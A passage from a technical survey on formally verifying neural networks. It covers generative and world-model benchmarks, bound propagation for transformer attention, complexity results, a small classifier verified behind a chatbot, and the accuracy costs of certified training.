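LinearizeNN uses the taxiing network from Katz and colleagues. LinearizeNN's proposers wanted to replace the network with linear formulas in a later analysis of the aircraft's motion. The property requires the network's output to stay within a margin of the formula for each region. The single counterexample means that one margin is too narrow, not that the aircraft leaves the taxiway. Six tools solved every problem, including SobolBox, whose claimed proofs rely on sampling.

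The third benchmark tests whether a classifier still recognises a handwritten digit when the digit is slanted. A generative model, which Kaulen and colleagues do not identify as a GAN, takes an image and a description of the slant and produces the altered image. Of the 792 inputs, 784 are the original pixels and stay fixed, so only eight can vary. The resulting images can differ from the original by far more per pixel than the usual robustness properties allow. However, the proof covers slanting only as the model learned it. An engineer could check the model against an exact geometric formula for slanting, but no such formula exists for rain or dirt.

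In all three benchmarks, the random numbers are ordinary inputs to the verifier, so they add a few input dimensions but need no special method.

### Diffusion models and world models

Diffusion models have largely replaced GANs for general image generation. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps, running the network at each step. A verifier would have to unroll all these steps, as it does for a recurrent network, so a diffusion model would be awkward to use in place of a camera in a proof.

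*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) replaces the GAN with a small world model, a network that renders the scene in a single pass. Its latent variables are physical quantities such as lighting, each with a stated range. A GAN's latent variables have no direct physical meaning, so an assessor can't tell from a range of −0.8 to 0.8 which conditions a proof covers. Training a world model needs no discriminator, because a simulator supplies the correct image for each combination of state and conditions.

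Akinwande and colleagues tested their method on a car that must brake before a stationary obstacle, starting up to 60 metres away at up to 30 metres per second. Cai and colleagues had analysed the same system with a GAN in place of the camera, and left 38% of the 10,000 cells of starting distance and speed undecided. Using the same GAN, Akinwande and colleagues resolved all 10,000 cells in 1,043 hours of GPU time. They proved 6,536 cells safe and found a collision in each of the other 3,464.

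Most of those collisions are unavoidable. At full braking the modelled car decelerates at 7.93 m/s², so it needs about 57 metres to stop from 30 m/s. Collisions affect 35% of the cells, and by the same calculation, no controller could stop the car in time from about 32% of the starting states.

The GAN's images are weaker than the proof in this result. Structural similarity, a measure that equals 1 for identical images, averaged only 0.449 between the GAN's images and new simulator images. The GAN reproduced the average brightness of the scene but lost its structure. The verifier therefore reached a verdict on every cell, but for a simulated camera whose images differ considerably from the simulator's.

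The world model reached a structural similarity of 0.713 with 30,000 parameters, while the GAN had 430,000 parameters. For colour images, the world model reached 0.823 with 29,000 parameters, while a GAN with 3.86 million reached 0.489. Part of this advantage is expected because the world model was trained directly to maximise structural similarity, but it also had lower pixel errors.

With the colour world model, Akinwande and colleagues have so far proved 4,677 cells safe and found collisions in 3,498. Nearly all of the remaining 1,825 have not yet been analysed. To obtain these results, they replaced the benchmark's attention-based perception network with a convolutional one, so the proofs do not apply to the original system. They also state that no formal guarantee connects the world model to the camera it replaces, and they have trained and tested the model only on simulated images.

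## Attention models and transformers

A transformer processes all the elements of a sequence at once, such as the words of a sentence or the patches of an image. For each element, an operation called attention computes how much to draw on each of the others. Attention connects any two elements directly, whereas an LSTM passes information along the sequence through a fixed-size state.

Transformers began in language processing and spread to images and control. In *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) name autonomous driving and healthcare as safety-critical fields where transformers are increasingly used. The original version of the braking system that Akinwande and colleagues analysed also used attention. Chatbots that answer medical questions are safety-relevant too, since a misleading answer can lead a patient to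 do something harmful.

### Queries, keys and values

The network first turns each element of the sequence, called a token, into a list of numbers. An attention head then multiplies this list by three weight matrices to obtain a query q, a key k and a value v for each token. The query of token i and the key of token j together determine a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

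$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_l e^{s_{il}}}, \qquad y_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j$$

Here $d_k$ is the number of entries in a query or key, and $y_i$ is the head's output for token i. If the rows of the matrices Q, K and V contain the queries, keys and values, the whole calculation fits on one line:

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\mathsf T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

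Suppose queries, keys and values are single numbers. A token has the query 1 and attends to two tokens with keys 2 and 0 and values 10 and 0. The scores are 2 and 0, the weights are 0.88 and 0.12, and the output is 8.8. If a change in the input turns the query into −1, the first score becomes −2, the weights swap, and the output drops to 1.2, even though the two values have not changed. In a feedforward layer, training would have fixed the weights on these values for every input.

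A transformer layer contains several attention heads with separate weight matrices. The layer adds the heads' outputs to each token, then runs a small feedforward network on each token separately and adds that result too. GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, has 12 layers with 12 heads each. It represents each token with 768 numbers, and each head's queries, keys and values have 64 numbers each. It also uses a mask, so each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens.

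Before these steps, GPT-2 applies layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers in each token:

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = g \odot \frac{x - \bar x}{\sqrt{\mathrm{var}(x) + \epsilon}} + b$$

Layer normalization subtracts the token's mean and divides by its standard deviation, with a small constant ε to prevent division by zero. It then multiplies by a gain g and adds a bias b, both learned in training. The division can greatly magnify small changes. Ignoring ε, the gain and the bias, a token (1.99, 2.01) becomes (−1, 1), while (2.01, 1.99) becomes (1, −1). A verifier that cannot rule out a standard deviation close to zero therefore has to allow for very large changes in the output.

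### Planes above and below a product

An attention head computes scores by multiplying queries by keys, both of which depend on the input. For 128 tokens and 64 numbers per query, this takes 128 × 128 × 64 = 1,048,576 products, and multiplying the weights by the values takes as many again. Doubling the number of tokens quadruples both counts. An LSTM with 32 units computes only 96 products of two input-dependent numbers per time step.

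Linear bound propagation needs a flat plane above the product and another below it. Suppose q and k both lie between −1 and 1. Two planes that never fall below the product qk are

$$U_1 = q - k + 1, \qquad U_2 = k - q + 1$$

The first plane exceeds the product qk by (1 + q)(1 − k). At q = 1 and k = −1, the product is −1 but the plane gives 3, so the error is 4. The second plane is exact there but has an error of 4 at the opposite corner, q = −1 and k = 1.

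Taking the lower of the two planes at every point reduces the largest error to 1. The two planes' errors multiply to (1 − q²)(1 − k²), which is never more than 1, so they cannot both exceed 1. The error is largest at the centre, where qk is 0 and both planes give 1.

Taking the lower of two planes at each point does not give a single plane. If a verifier kept both planes, each product could double the number of combinations. The first linear bounds for transformers, by Shi, Zhang and colleagues in 2020, therefore always used the same one of the two planes. Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues introduced DeepT in 2021, a verifier that uses zonotopes adapted to several ways of measuring distance.

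Liu and colleagues found a way to use both planes without keeping both. Their method, BuFFeT, starts from the identity

$$\min(U_1, U_2) = U_1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(U_1 - U_2)$$

and replaces the ReLU by a straight line below it with a slope α between 0 and 1, as verifiers do for feedforward networks. The result is a single plane, (1 − α)U₁ + αU₂. In the example, α = ½ gives a flat bound of 1, which is never more than 2 above the product. The 2020 method corresponds to α = 0.

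One version of BuFFeT uses a quick rule to choose 0 or 1 for each product. The rule compares how far U₁ − U₂ can rise above zero with how far it can fall below. These distances are equal in the example, as they are whenever the verifier has only separate ranges for q and k. The rule can therefore help only when the verifier has tighter limits on the difference, for instance because q and k come from the same word. The other version adjusts all the slopes by gradient descent until the proof succeeds or time runs out.

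### BuFFeT on sentiment classifiers

Liu and colleagues tested both versions on ten transformers that classify film or business reviews as positive or negative. Eight had one to six layers, and two were versions of TinyBERT, a compact language model with four layers. They ran 140 tasks on each transformer, 1,400 in all. In each task, they changed the numbers representing one word and looked for the largest change for which the tool could prove that the classification stays the same.

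On one-layer models, the new planes gained little. In the best cases with six layers, the optimised version proved robustness to changes 3.6 times as large as the 2020 method could, and the quick rule to changes 1.8 times as large. On TinyBERT, the largest improvement was about 2.7 times. The quick rule was sometimes worse than the 2020 method on the deeper models, while the optimised version was worse on only one task.

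The difference between shallow and deep models makes sense because only one word varies at the input. In the first layer's attention scores, two varying numbers are multiplied only where that word's query is multiplied by its own key, which gives 64 such products per head. Attention then spreads the change to the other words, so nearly every query and key varies in the second layer.

The table gives the average time for a task on one of the two sets of reviews.

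| Model | 2020 method | BuFFeT, quick rule | BuFFeT, optimised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 0.06 s | 0.09 s | 5.8 s |
| 3 layers | 1.1 s | 1.8 s | 102 s |
| 6 layers | 11 s | 13 s | 974 s |
| TinyBERT | 4.3 s | 5.3 s | 281 s |

The proofs' limited coverage is a more serious problem than the 16 minutes, which an assessor might accept for an important property. Eight of the ten models use a simplified design whose normalisation does not divide by the standard deviation, so their proofs avoid one of the hardest operations in an ordinary transformer. Each proof also covers changes to only one word of one sentence.

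### Why the softmax is not the main obstacle

The softmax looks harder to bound than a product because it divides one exponential by a sum of many. Bounding each weight separately can make the output bounds far too loose. Suppose two tokens have scores between −1 and 1, so each weight lies between 0.12 and 0.88. If both values are 10, the output is always 10 because the weights add up to 1. A method that treats the weights as independent gives a range of 2.4 to 17.6.

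A method that handles all the weights together avoids this error. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) shows that if every score has its own range and the values are fixed, the worst case is easy to compute exactly. The output is largest when the tokens with the highest values have their highest scores and the others have their lowest. A program sorts the tokens by value and tries every place to divide the list, which gives only 129 cases for 128 tokens.

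The difficulty comes from the step before the softmax. Ataei proves that finding the worst case is NP-hard for a single head with two tokens, if each number in both tokens has its own range and one of the tokens supplies the query. This holds even if the values are fixed.

The proof turns a known hard problem into one of maximizing an attention score. The hard problem is to divide the points of a network into two groups so that as many connections as possible run between the groups. If each number in the two tokens can vary between −1 and 1, the score is highest when every number is at one of its limits, and choosing those limits amounts to choosing a group for each point. The number of tokens is fixed at two, so the problem becomes harder as the tokens get longer.

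A rough answer can be just as hard to guarantee. Ataei also proves that, unless P = NP, no fast method can always compute an upper bound within 1/200 of the output's range. This holds when the score between the two tokens can vary by 1.12 to 2, which is not extreme. Both results depend on each number having its own range, as in most robustness properties. If the property instead limits the total distance each token can move, the two-token case with fixed values is easy. Ataei leaves open the cases with more tokens or varying values.

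### An exact answer when the query is fixed

If the query token does not vary, each score and value depends on one token only. The head's output is then a weighted average that a program can maximise exactly. Suppose one token has score 0 and value 0, and another has score x and value 1 − x, where x lies between −1 and 1. The output is

$$y = \frac{e^x(1-x)}{1+e^x}$$

Bounding the weight and the value separately gives at most 0.73 × 2 = 1.46. To find the true maximum, the program asks whether y can reach some number λ. Multiplying by the denominator and rearranging turns this into the condition

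$$e^x(1 - x - \lambda) \ge \lambda \quad \text{for some } x$$

The left side is largest at x = −λ, where it equals e<sup>−λ</sup>. For λ = 0.5 this is 0.61, so the output can reach 0.5. For λ = 0.6 it is 0.55, so the output cannot reach 0.6. Testing values between these two gives a maximum of 0.567, much less than 1.46.

With many tokens, the condition becomes a sum with one term per token, and the program maximises each term separately. This typically took 0.13 seconds on a GPT-2 head. The same approach works when each token can be any word from a list, such as a set of synonyms. If the query also varies, the program solves the problem once for each possible query word.

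The same attention head can be easy or hard to analyse, depending on which tokens the property allows to vary. This suggests that an architecture does not have a fixed degree of verifiability. The easy case, in which the query is fixed, is rare in a complete transformer. The query may be fixed in the first layer if the property keeps its token fixed, but in later layers it usually depends on all the tokens that vary.

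### How loose the bounds are on GPT-2

Because the general problem is hard, Ataei developed an approximate method for cases where the query varies. It bounds the weights and the changes in the tokens together, whereas linear bound propagation bounds one operation at a time. Ataei compared it with CROWN, the bound-propagation method on which α,β-CROWN builds, on all 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small and five short texts.

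After normalisation, every token could move by a given percentage of its length. The table shows how much each method typically overestimated the largest output, as a percentage of the range over which the output can move. A 100% error means the overestimate equals that range.

| Permitted change per token | CROWN | Ataei's method |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8.3% | 0.9% |
| 0.2% | 19% | 1.9% |
| 0.5% | 64% | 4.8% |
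| 1% | 217% | 9.8% |

These errors may be slightly overstated, because Ataei compared the bounds with the largest outputs that a search could find. With a fixed query, where the exact solution was available as a reference, CROWN's error was about four to five times that of Ataei's method. Ataei's method gave the tighter bound in all 5,760 comparisons.

Ataei's method is also much slower than CROWN. CROWN took at most 0.02 seconds per head, while Ataei's method typically took 22 seconds with a varying query that attends to five tokens. For 13 tokens, the typical time rose to 382 seconds, so analysing all 144 heads would take about 15 hours. An ordinary sentence can easily have more than 13 tokens, and analysing heads separately still leaves out their combined effect.

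Bound propagation loses the most precision when it combines bounds on separate quantities. Ataei attributes this loss to adding up worst cases that cannot occur together. For example, layer normalisation uses the variance of the numbers that represent a token. If a token can move only a short distance in total, it cannot move that far in all 768 directions at once. A method that bounds the square of each number separately allows for this impossible case, and overestimates the change in the variance by a factor of 767.

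Ataei's formula predicts that CROWN overestimates the curved part of a GPT-2 layer's response by a factor of about 140. The curved part is what remains after subtracting the best straight-line approximation at the original input. In tests with small changes, CROWN's bounds were 1.3 to 2.3 times as large as the formula predicts. Adjusting the slopes of the planes does not remove this kind of error. When a verifier returns "unknown" for a large transformer, the assessor therefore learns almost nothing about whether the network is fragile.

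### Inputs of any length

Each of these results concerns a fixed number of tokens. A transformer can accept longer sequences with the same weights, so a developer might want to prove a property for every length.

A transformer encoder processes a complete input without generating text. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, by Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, proves that if arithmetic is exact, no algorithm can decide, for every encoder of a type common in theoretical work, whether some input leads to a given output.

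An attention head that computes with a fixed number of digits cannot distinguish arbitrarily many tokens. Suppose the hardware stores weights in steps of 1/256, and a head attends equally to 1,000 tokens. Each weight should be 0.001 but rounds to zero, so none of the tokens affects the head's output. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange showed that the question becomes decidable for encoders with such fixed-width arithmetic. In the worst case, the running time can still grow exponentially, even for a method allowed to guess the right solution.

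Most products limit the input length in software, but the assessor still has to check which lengths a proof covers. A proof for sentences of exactly 20 tokens does not apply once a user adds a word, and a proof for a shorter sentence padded with empty tokens depends on the mask that hides them. The developer should verify inputs of the maximum permitted length and a range of shorter lengths, using the product's mask.

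### The vision transformer benchmark

The image transformers in the verification competition are complete networks, unlike Ataei's single attention heads. To make them verifiable, the α,β-CROWN team gave them only two or three layers, with three heads per layer, and replaced layer normalisation with batch normalisation, which divides by a constant after training.

Both networks classify 32 × 32 pixel images from CIFAR-10. The two-layer network cuts each image into four patches of 16 × 16 pixels, and the three-layer network cuts it into 16 patches of 8 × 8. Each attention head therefore computes scores for only 16 pairs of patches in the two-layer network and 256 in the three-layer one. A 224 × 224 pixel photograph cut into 16 × 16 patches would have 196 patches and 38,416 pairs.

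The team trained both networks to resist small changes to the input image. During training, an attack searched for harmful changes of up to 2/255 per pixel value for the two-layer network and 1/255 for the three-layer network. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the three-layer network's training also gave a small weight to keeping interval bounds tight. Both networks' accuracy on unaltered images, about 60%, would be too low for almost any safety function.

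The best tool solved 125 of 200 problems, but the team had filtered the images beforehand, so an assessor cannot infer from this result how many ordinary images have a proof. For a product, the developer should report results for a random sample of images, including the misclassified ones.

Fewer tools can handle transformers than plain networks. Ladner and colleagues list 13 tools for 2026. All of them entered the ACAS Xu benchmark, but five did not enter the vision transformer benchmark. Some of those five only partly support the individual operations, or support only networks with ReLUs.

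### From verified to deployed models

The table compares the models in these studies. The last column matters as much as the size, because none of the studies verified a whole GPT-2.

| Model | Layers | Heads per layer | Numbers per token | What the analysis covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformers, competition | 2 and 3 | 3 | not stated | The whole network, with every pixel varying slightly |
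| Largest review classifiers, BuFFeT | 6 | 8 | 512 | The whole network, with one word varying |
| TinyBERT, BuFFeT | 4 | 12 | 312 | The whole network, with one word varying |
| GPT-2 small, Ataei | 12 | 12 | 768 | Mainly single heads, with every token varying |

GPT-2 small has about 124 million parameters, some 1,600 times as many as the larger vision transformer. Current language models commonly have billions. Deployed models are also harder to verify because they have more layers, tokens and products of varying quantities, and because they usually keep the normalisation that the smaller models leave out.

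Faster computers alone are unlikely to close this gap. The same bound propagation on a larger model would produce sound bounds, but they would probably be too loose to prove anything, because the excess that Ataei measured within one GPT-2 layer would carry over into the bounds for the next. Tighter methods exist for single heads but have not yet been extended through many layers.

Text generation is also difficult to verify because a language model produces one token per run, adds it to the input and runs again. A 200-token answer takes 200 runs, often with random sampling at each. A proof about one run could establish which token comes next for a set of inputs, but not that the whole answer is medically safe. Proving that would also require a precise definition of a safe answer, which nobody can write as a set of output numbers.

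### A small classifier behind a language model

Developers can avoid analysing a large model by verifying only a small network that uses its output. The safeNLP benchmark does this with two message classifiers, one for medical questions and one for questions about whether a chatbot is human. Kaulen and colleagues explain that EU law requires a chatbot to disclose that it is not human when asked.

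The process has five steps:

1. A language model called Sentence-BERT turns each example sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The benchmark uses 30 numbers per sentence.
2. A program creates variants of the sentence by changing characters and words, and another language model rewrites it.
3. Sentence-BERT computes the embeddings of all the variants.
4. The program finds the smallest box that contains these embeddings, with a lower and an upper limit for each of the 30 numbers.
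5. A verifier checks whether the classifier gives the right answer for every point in the box.

The classifier is a small feedforward network with about 4,200 parameters, and α,β-CROWN solved all 1,080 problems in 2025, each within 20 seconds.

If the verifier proves the property for a box around the embedding of "Are you a robot?", the classifier will recognise every message whose embedding falls inside that box. The proof does not establish that every way of asking the question falls inside it. Sentence-BERT, which computes the embeddings, is itself a transformer, and nobody has bounded its output for new sentences.

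A new variant can easily fall outside the limits. Suppose the developer generates 100 variants, and a user's message behaves like one more variant from the same source. Each of the message's 30 numbers then has a 99/101, or 98%, chance of lying between the lowest and highest values among the 100 variants. If the 30 numbers varied independently, the chance that all of them lie within the limits would be 0.98<sup>30</sup>, or about 55%. With 1,000 variants, it would rise to 94%. The numbers in a real embedding are not independent, and real users do not phrase questions as a program does, so the developer has to measure the coverage with messages from actual users.

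The box can also contain sentences that the classifier should reject, because sentences with different meanings may have similar embeddings, especially if they differ by one word such as "not". A proof for the box then guarantees that the classifier accepts these sentences too. A larger box covers more variants but is more likely to include such sentences. A counterexample in the box is a list of 30 numbers, and there may be no sentence that produces it.

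The proofs are useful to the assessor despite these limits. Checking whether a message falls inside a box takes 60 comparisons, so the software can do it for every message. The software can rely on the classifier inside the proved boxes and handle all other messages more cautiously, for example by always disclosing that the chatbot is not human. The developer should report how often real messages fall into a proved box and test separately for messages that fall into one but should not. Every update to Sentence-BERT changes the embeddings, so the developer has to compute new boxes and repeat the proofs.

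### Small changes in embeddings and real changes in words

BuFFeT's properties have a related weakness. They cover every point within a given distance of a word's embedding, but words are separate points, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that such a region may contain few meaningful ones. A developer could report a proof for a positive distance even though the region contains only the original word. The assessor should therefore ask for a list of the words in each proved region.

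For text, it is sometimes better to define the property over a finite list of inputs. If five words in a message can each take ten forms, there are 100,000 versions, and the developer can run the complete transformer on all of them, however large it is, without relaxation. If the network is deterministic and the test uses the product's own hardware and software, the result also includes the effects of rounding. With ten such words there are ten billion versions, which is too many for most large models.

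The same approach suits short commands to a robot or a vehicle if the software accepts only a limited vocabulary, but not images, because even 100 pixels with two possible values each allow about 10<sup>30</sup> combinations. For a camera-based transformer, the assessor should first ask whether the safety function can use a smaller network, or whether another component can keep the system safe when the transformer is wrong.

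## Choosing or training a network so that it can be verified

If a network is hard to verify, its developer can restrict the architecture, for example by removing its memory, or keep the architecture and train it differently. Both options test the claim that flexible networks are harder to verify. If the claim is right, restricting the architecture should help, and retraining without changing it should make little difference.

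### Replacing smooth functions and memory

A verifier can split a ReLU network into exact linear cases, which it cannot do with sigmoids or tanhs. Replacing these with ReLUs in a feedforward network usually barely reduces accuracy, since most developers use ReLUs anyway. In an LSTM, a developer can replace each sigmoid gate with a straight line clipped at 0 and 1, but the verifier's bounds stay loose because the gates still multiply other varying values.

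Smooth functions can also enter through the model of the vehicle. Kaulen and colleagues describe a benchmark on the stability of a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors. The proof relies on a Lyapunov function, which measures distance from the target state and must keep decreasing. To avoid trigonometric functions, the α,β-CROWN team trained a small ReLU network to imitate the drone's motion. α,β-CROWN then solved all 80 problems, 68 of them with proofs.

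Those proofs apply to the imitated motion. To extend them to the original equations, the developer has to bound the difference between the two. Suppose the imitated next state is always within 0.01 of the correct one, and V changes by at most 3 per unit of distance. V could then be 0.03 higher than calculated, so the proof has to show that the calculated V falls by more than 0.03 at each step. Near the target, V is too small to fall by that much, so the developer can prove only that the drone reaches a small region around the target.

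Networks with smooth functions can sometimes still be verified. α,β-CROWN solved 63 of 69 problems in the power-grid benchmark, which contains sines and cosines. It therefore makes sense to try verifying the original network first.

Removing memory has a more obvious drawback, which is that the network can use only the readings in its input window. A window of 60 one-second readings cannot reveal that a temperature has been rising slowly for three hours, and a three-hour window would need 10,800 readings per sensor. The Collins Aerospace networks read a fixed window of sensor values and are easy to verify, but the benchmark has no LSTM for the same task, so it doesn't show how much accuracy is lost by using a window.

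Ordinary software can supply some of the missing history, for instance as a running average:

$$s_t = 0.999\,s_{t-1} + 0.001\,x_t$$

The network receives a running average of the sensor's readings as one extra input. An engineer can confirm from the formula that if the average starts within the sensor's range, it stays there. The verifier has to cover every combination of average and recent readings, including some that could never occur, but it no longer has to unroll thousands of steps.

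### Properties that hold by construction

If all weights are zero or positive and the activation function never decreases, raising an input can never lower the output. For the aircraft component, such a network could use the signs of wear to estimate how much life has been used up, and the software could subtract the result from a fixed total. More wear would then never increase the estimated remaining life, whichever two windows are compared. To verify this, the assessor only has to check that no weight is negative.

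With ReLUs, however, the restriction that makes such a network easier to verify also limits it to convex functions, whose slope never decreases. Wear that levels off at 1 follows min(x, 1) = x − ReLU(x − 1), which needs a negative weight. Without that weight, the network would have to predict that wear keeps growing, unless the developer added units that take minimums.

Layers with a Lipschitz bound also allow local robustness to be proved with little computation. Suppose the design guarantees that the output never moves further than the input, measured as straight-line distance. The gap between two scores then changes by at most √2 times the distance the input moves. If the winning score leads by m, no input change smaller than m/√2 can alter the decision. Finding m takes a single run of the network.

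For 3,072 pixel values that may each change by 1/255, the image moves by at most √3072/255, or 0.22, so a lead of 0.31 is enough. An ordinary network rarely benefits from this calculation because the layers' constants multiply. Ten layers with a constant of 1.5 each give a total of 58, which makes the required lead 58 times as large. Designing for a low constant reduces accuracy. The certified autoencoders of Barrett and colleagues, for example, reconstructed images poorly when their constants were too low.

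### Lattice networks

A two-level lattice network arranges linear functions ℓ₁, ℓ₂, … into sets S₁, S₂, … and computes

$$f(x) = \max_j \; \min_{i \in S_j} \; \ell_i(x)$$

This form makes it easy to prove an upper limit c on the output, because the output exceeds c only if all the functions in some set exceed c at the same input. For example, a set containing the functions x and 2 − x can never push the output above 1, because x > 1 and 2 − x > 1 contradict each other. A standard linear program can check each set, so a network with 64 sets needs 64 programs, however many inputs it has.

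Lower limits are harder to verify, because every input must have at least one set whose functions all reach c. The boundaries where ℓᵢ(x) = c divide the input space into regions, which a program can check one by one. With 64 functions, there are up to 2,081 regions for two input variables and up to about 8.3 million for five.

The competition's lattice networks have two inputs, each between −2 and 2. α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, PyRAT and CORA solved all 32 problems without using an algorithm designed for lattices. nnenum found all 17 counterexamples but only one of the 15 proofs, and NNV found no proofs, so the regular structure did not help every general-purpose tool.

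With enough linear functions, a lattice network can represent any function that a ReLU network can. Using one can therefore make some properties easier to prove without reducing the range of functions the network can represent, although the number of linear functions needed may be impractically large. The benchmark cannot show the effect on accuracy, because its networks were generated at random instead of being trained for a task.

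### Binary weights

A binarised network limits its weights, its activations or both to −1 and 1. Binary weights take up one bit each instead of the usual 32, which suits small processors in vehicles. If everything is binary, the sums are whole numbers, so rounding cannot invalidate a proof.

The competition includes three such networks for recognising traffic signs. Their developers trained them on German signs and also tested two of them on Belgian and Chinese ones.

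| Image size | Parameters | Of these, not binary | German signs | Belgian signs | Chinese signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 1,775,264 | 2,368 | 96.45% | 88.17% | 81.50% |
| 48 × 48 | 905,120 | 832 | 95.28% | 87.78% | 83.90% |
| 30 × 30 | 1,005,584 | 0 | 81.54% | – | – |

The purely binary network is by far the least accurate. It also uses the smallest images and a different arrangement of layers, so the table does not show how much of the lost accuracy comes from the weights.

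Binarisation failed as a way to obtain proofs here, since α,β-CROWN refuted 43 of the 45 properties and left the other two undecided. The properties cover three images for each of three networks, and allow each pixel value to change by up to 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15, presumably on a scale of 0 to 255. A counterexample for a change of 1 also refutes the properties for larger changes. With only two properties undecided, the smallest change must have been enough to alter the decision for at least seven of the nine pairs of network and image. These networks are fragile, and restricting their weights cannot make a false property provable.

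### A small network that imitates a large one

A developer can train a small network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. The student may learn more from the teacher's scores than from labels alone, since the scores also show which wrong answers the teacher scored highly. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) and *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) combine this idea with training for verifiability.

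A proof about the student does not cover the teacher, so the simplest solution is to install only the student. If the student is not accurate enough, the product can run both networks and limit the teacher's output. Suppose a verifier proves that the student's steering command stays within 10 degrees, and the software limits the teacher's command to within 2 degrees of the student's. The final command then stays within 12 degrees, whatever the teacher computes. However, the system loses the teacher's greater accuracy where the two networks differ most, which may be in unusual situations that the student never learned to handle.

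### Training for tight bounds

The most common way to train a verifiable network is to include a verifier's bounds in the loss function. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* places interval bound propagation at the core of all recent leading methods. For a layer Wx + b, an interval with centre μ and radius r becomes

$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r$$

where |W| is the weight matrix without its minus signs. The calculation is cheap enough to repeat at every training step.

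Rewarding tight interval bounds during training discourages weights that cancel, which lowers accuracy if the task depends on them. The two-neuron network from the section on feedforward networks, ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), has such weights, and its interval bound was 4, twice the true maximum. With different weights, the same architecture computes ReLU(2x₁) + ReLU(0), whose interval bound of 2 equals its true maximum. But the output of this second network does not depend on x₂, so at (0, 1) it returns 0, while the first network returns 1.

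Training usually starts with the ordinary loss and gradually adds the loss for the worst case that the bounds allow:

$$\kappa\,L_{\text{ordinary}} + (1-\kappa)\,L_{\text{worst case}}$$

Suppose a classifier with two classes puts the correct one ahead by 3, but the bounds allow it to fall behind by 1. The usual classification loss is 0.05 for the first value and 1.31 for the second. Weighting the two equally (κ = 0.5) gives a total of 0.68, so the example still has a strong effect on the weights during training, even though the network already classifies it correctly.

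Two newer methods estimate the worst case less pessimistically. SABR propagates a smaller box around a harmful input found by an attack. MTL-IBP averages the interval loss with the loss at such an input. Neither gives a sound bound during training. Researchers call all of these methods "certified training". The name can mislead an assessor, because the guarantee comes from a verifier that analyses the finished network.

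*Set-based training*, which CORA's developers use, replaces boxes with zonotopes. In the two-neuron network, a zonotope would preserve the fact that the two sums always add up to 2x₁. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) uses such sets to train and verify a network at the same time.

An earlier approach aimed to reduce case splits rather than tighten loose bounds. In 2019, Xiao and colleagues added a training penalty that is high for neurons whose sum can be either positive or negative. If the sum lies between l and u, the penalty is −tanh(1 + lu), which is close to 1 for l = −2 and u = 2, and close to −1 for l = 1 and u = 3. Training therefore favours stable neurons, whereas ReluSplitter creates unstable ones. In ReluSplitter's 2025 benchmark, which mixes original and rewritten networks, α,β-CROWN left 49 of 220 problems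 unsolved.

### One architecture, different training

CORA's developers built a benchmark to measure the effect of training. It uses one ReLU architecture, with seven layers of 250 neurons, for handwritten digits, house numbers and CIFAR-10. They trained it three times for each dataset, once in the ordinary way, once with interval bounds and once with sets. α,β-CROWN proved 22 of the 180 properties and found counterexamples to 131.

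The published totals combine the three training methods. In the list of individual results, all 17 proofs among the first 55 problems fall on every third problem. This may be because the benchmark cycles through the training methods, but it could also be cycling through its three datasets. A developer who cites this benchmark in favour of certified training should supply the counts for each method.

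The two navigation controllers in the closed-loop competition, which share one architecture, provide clearer evidence. CORA was about 180 times faster at verifying the one trained on sets than the other. A difference this large within one architecture contradicts the claim that flexibility determines verifiability.

### What certified training costs in accuracy

Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) compared four training methods on a seven-layer convolutional network in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*. They searched for the settings that give the best combinations of accuracy and certified accuracy. Accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly and for which α,β-CROWN proved, within 1,000 seconds, that no permitted change alters the decision.

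| Images and permitted change per pixel value | Method | Accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 0.3 | Interval bounds | 98.52% | 94.00% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Interval bounds | 71.40% | 55.54% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | SABR | 81.96% | 64.11% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 79.87% | 64.54% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 55.29% | 34.49% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | MTL-IBP | 39.75% | 30.67% |

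Certified training clearly lowers accuracy a lot on CIFAR-10. Networks with ordinary training commonly classify more than 90% of the images correctly, while at 8/255 the network in the table misclassifies almost half of them even when they are unaltered. The comparison is rough because the ordinarily trained networks often have other architectures. The loss of accuracy also depends heavily on the task. On handwritten digits it is small, even though each pixel may change by 30% of the brightness range.

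It also depends on how carefully the developer chooses the settings. For CROWN-IBP, an older method, the search found a network with 76.33% accuracy and 60.94% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, compared with 67.60% and 57.11% in an earlier benchmark. A developer who presents one certified network has shown only one point on the trade-off between accuracy and certified accuracy, so the assessor should ask for several.

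The figures in the table are somewhat too good because Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos chose the settings on the test images. They did this, as earlier researchers had, so that the results would be comparable. When they chose the settings on separate images, the results on CIFAR-10 were almost always worse. They conclude that earlier evaluations substantially overestimated performance on new images.

In a preliminary test of other architectures, a wider version of the network gave very good trade-offs between accuracy and certified accuracy. This is again evidence against the claim about flexibility, because the wider network can represent more functions. Shallower and narrower networks might have been easier to verify in other ways, but they did not generally offer a better trade-off.

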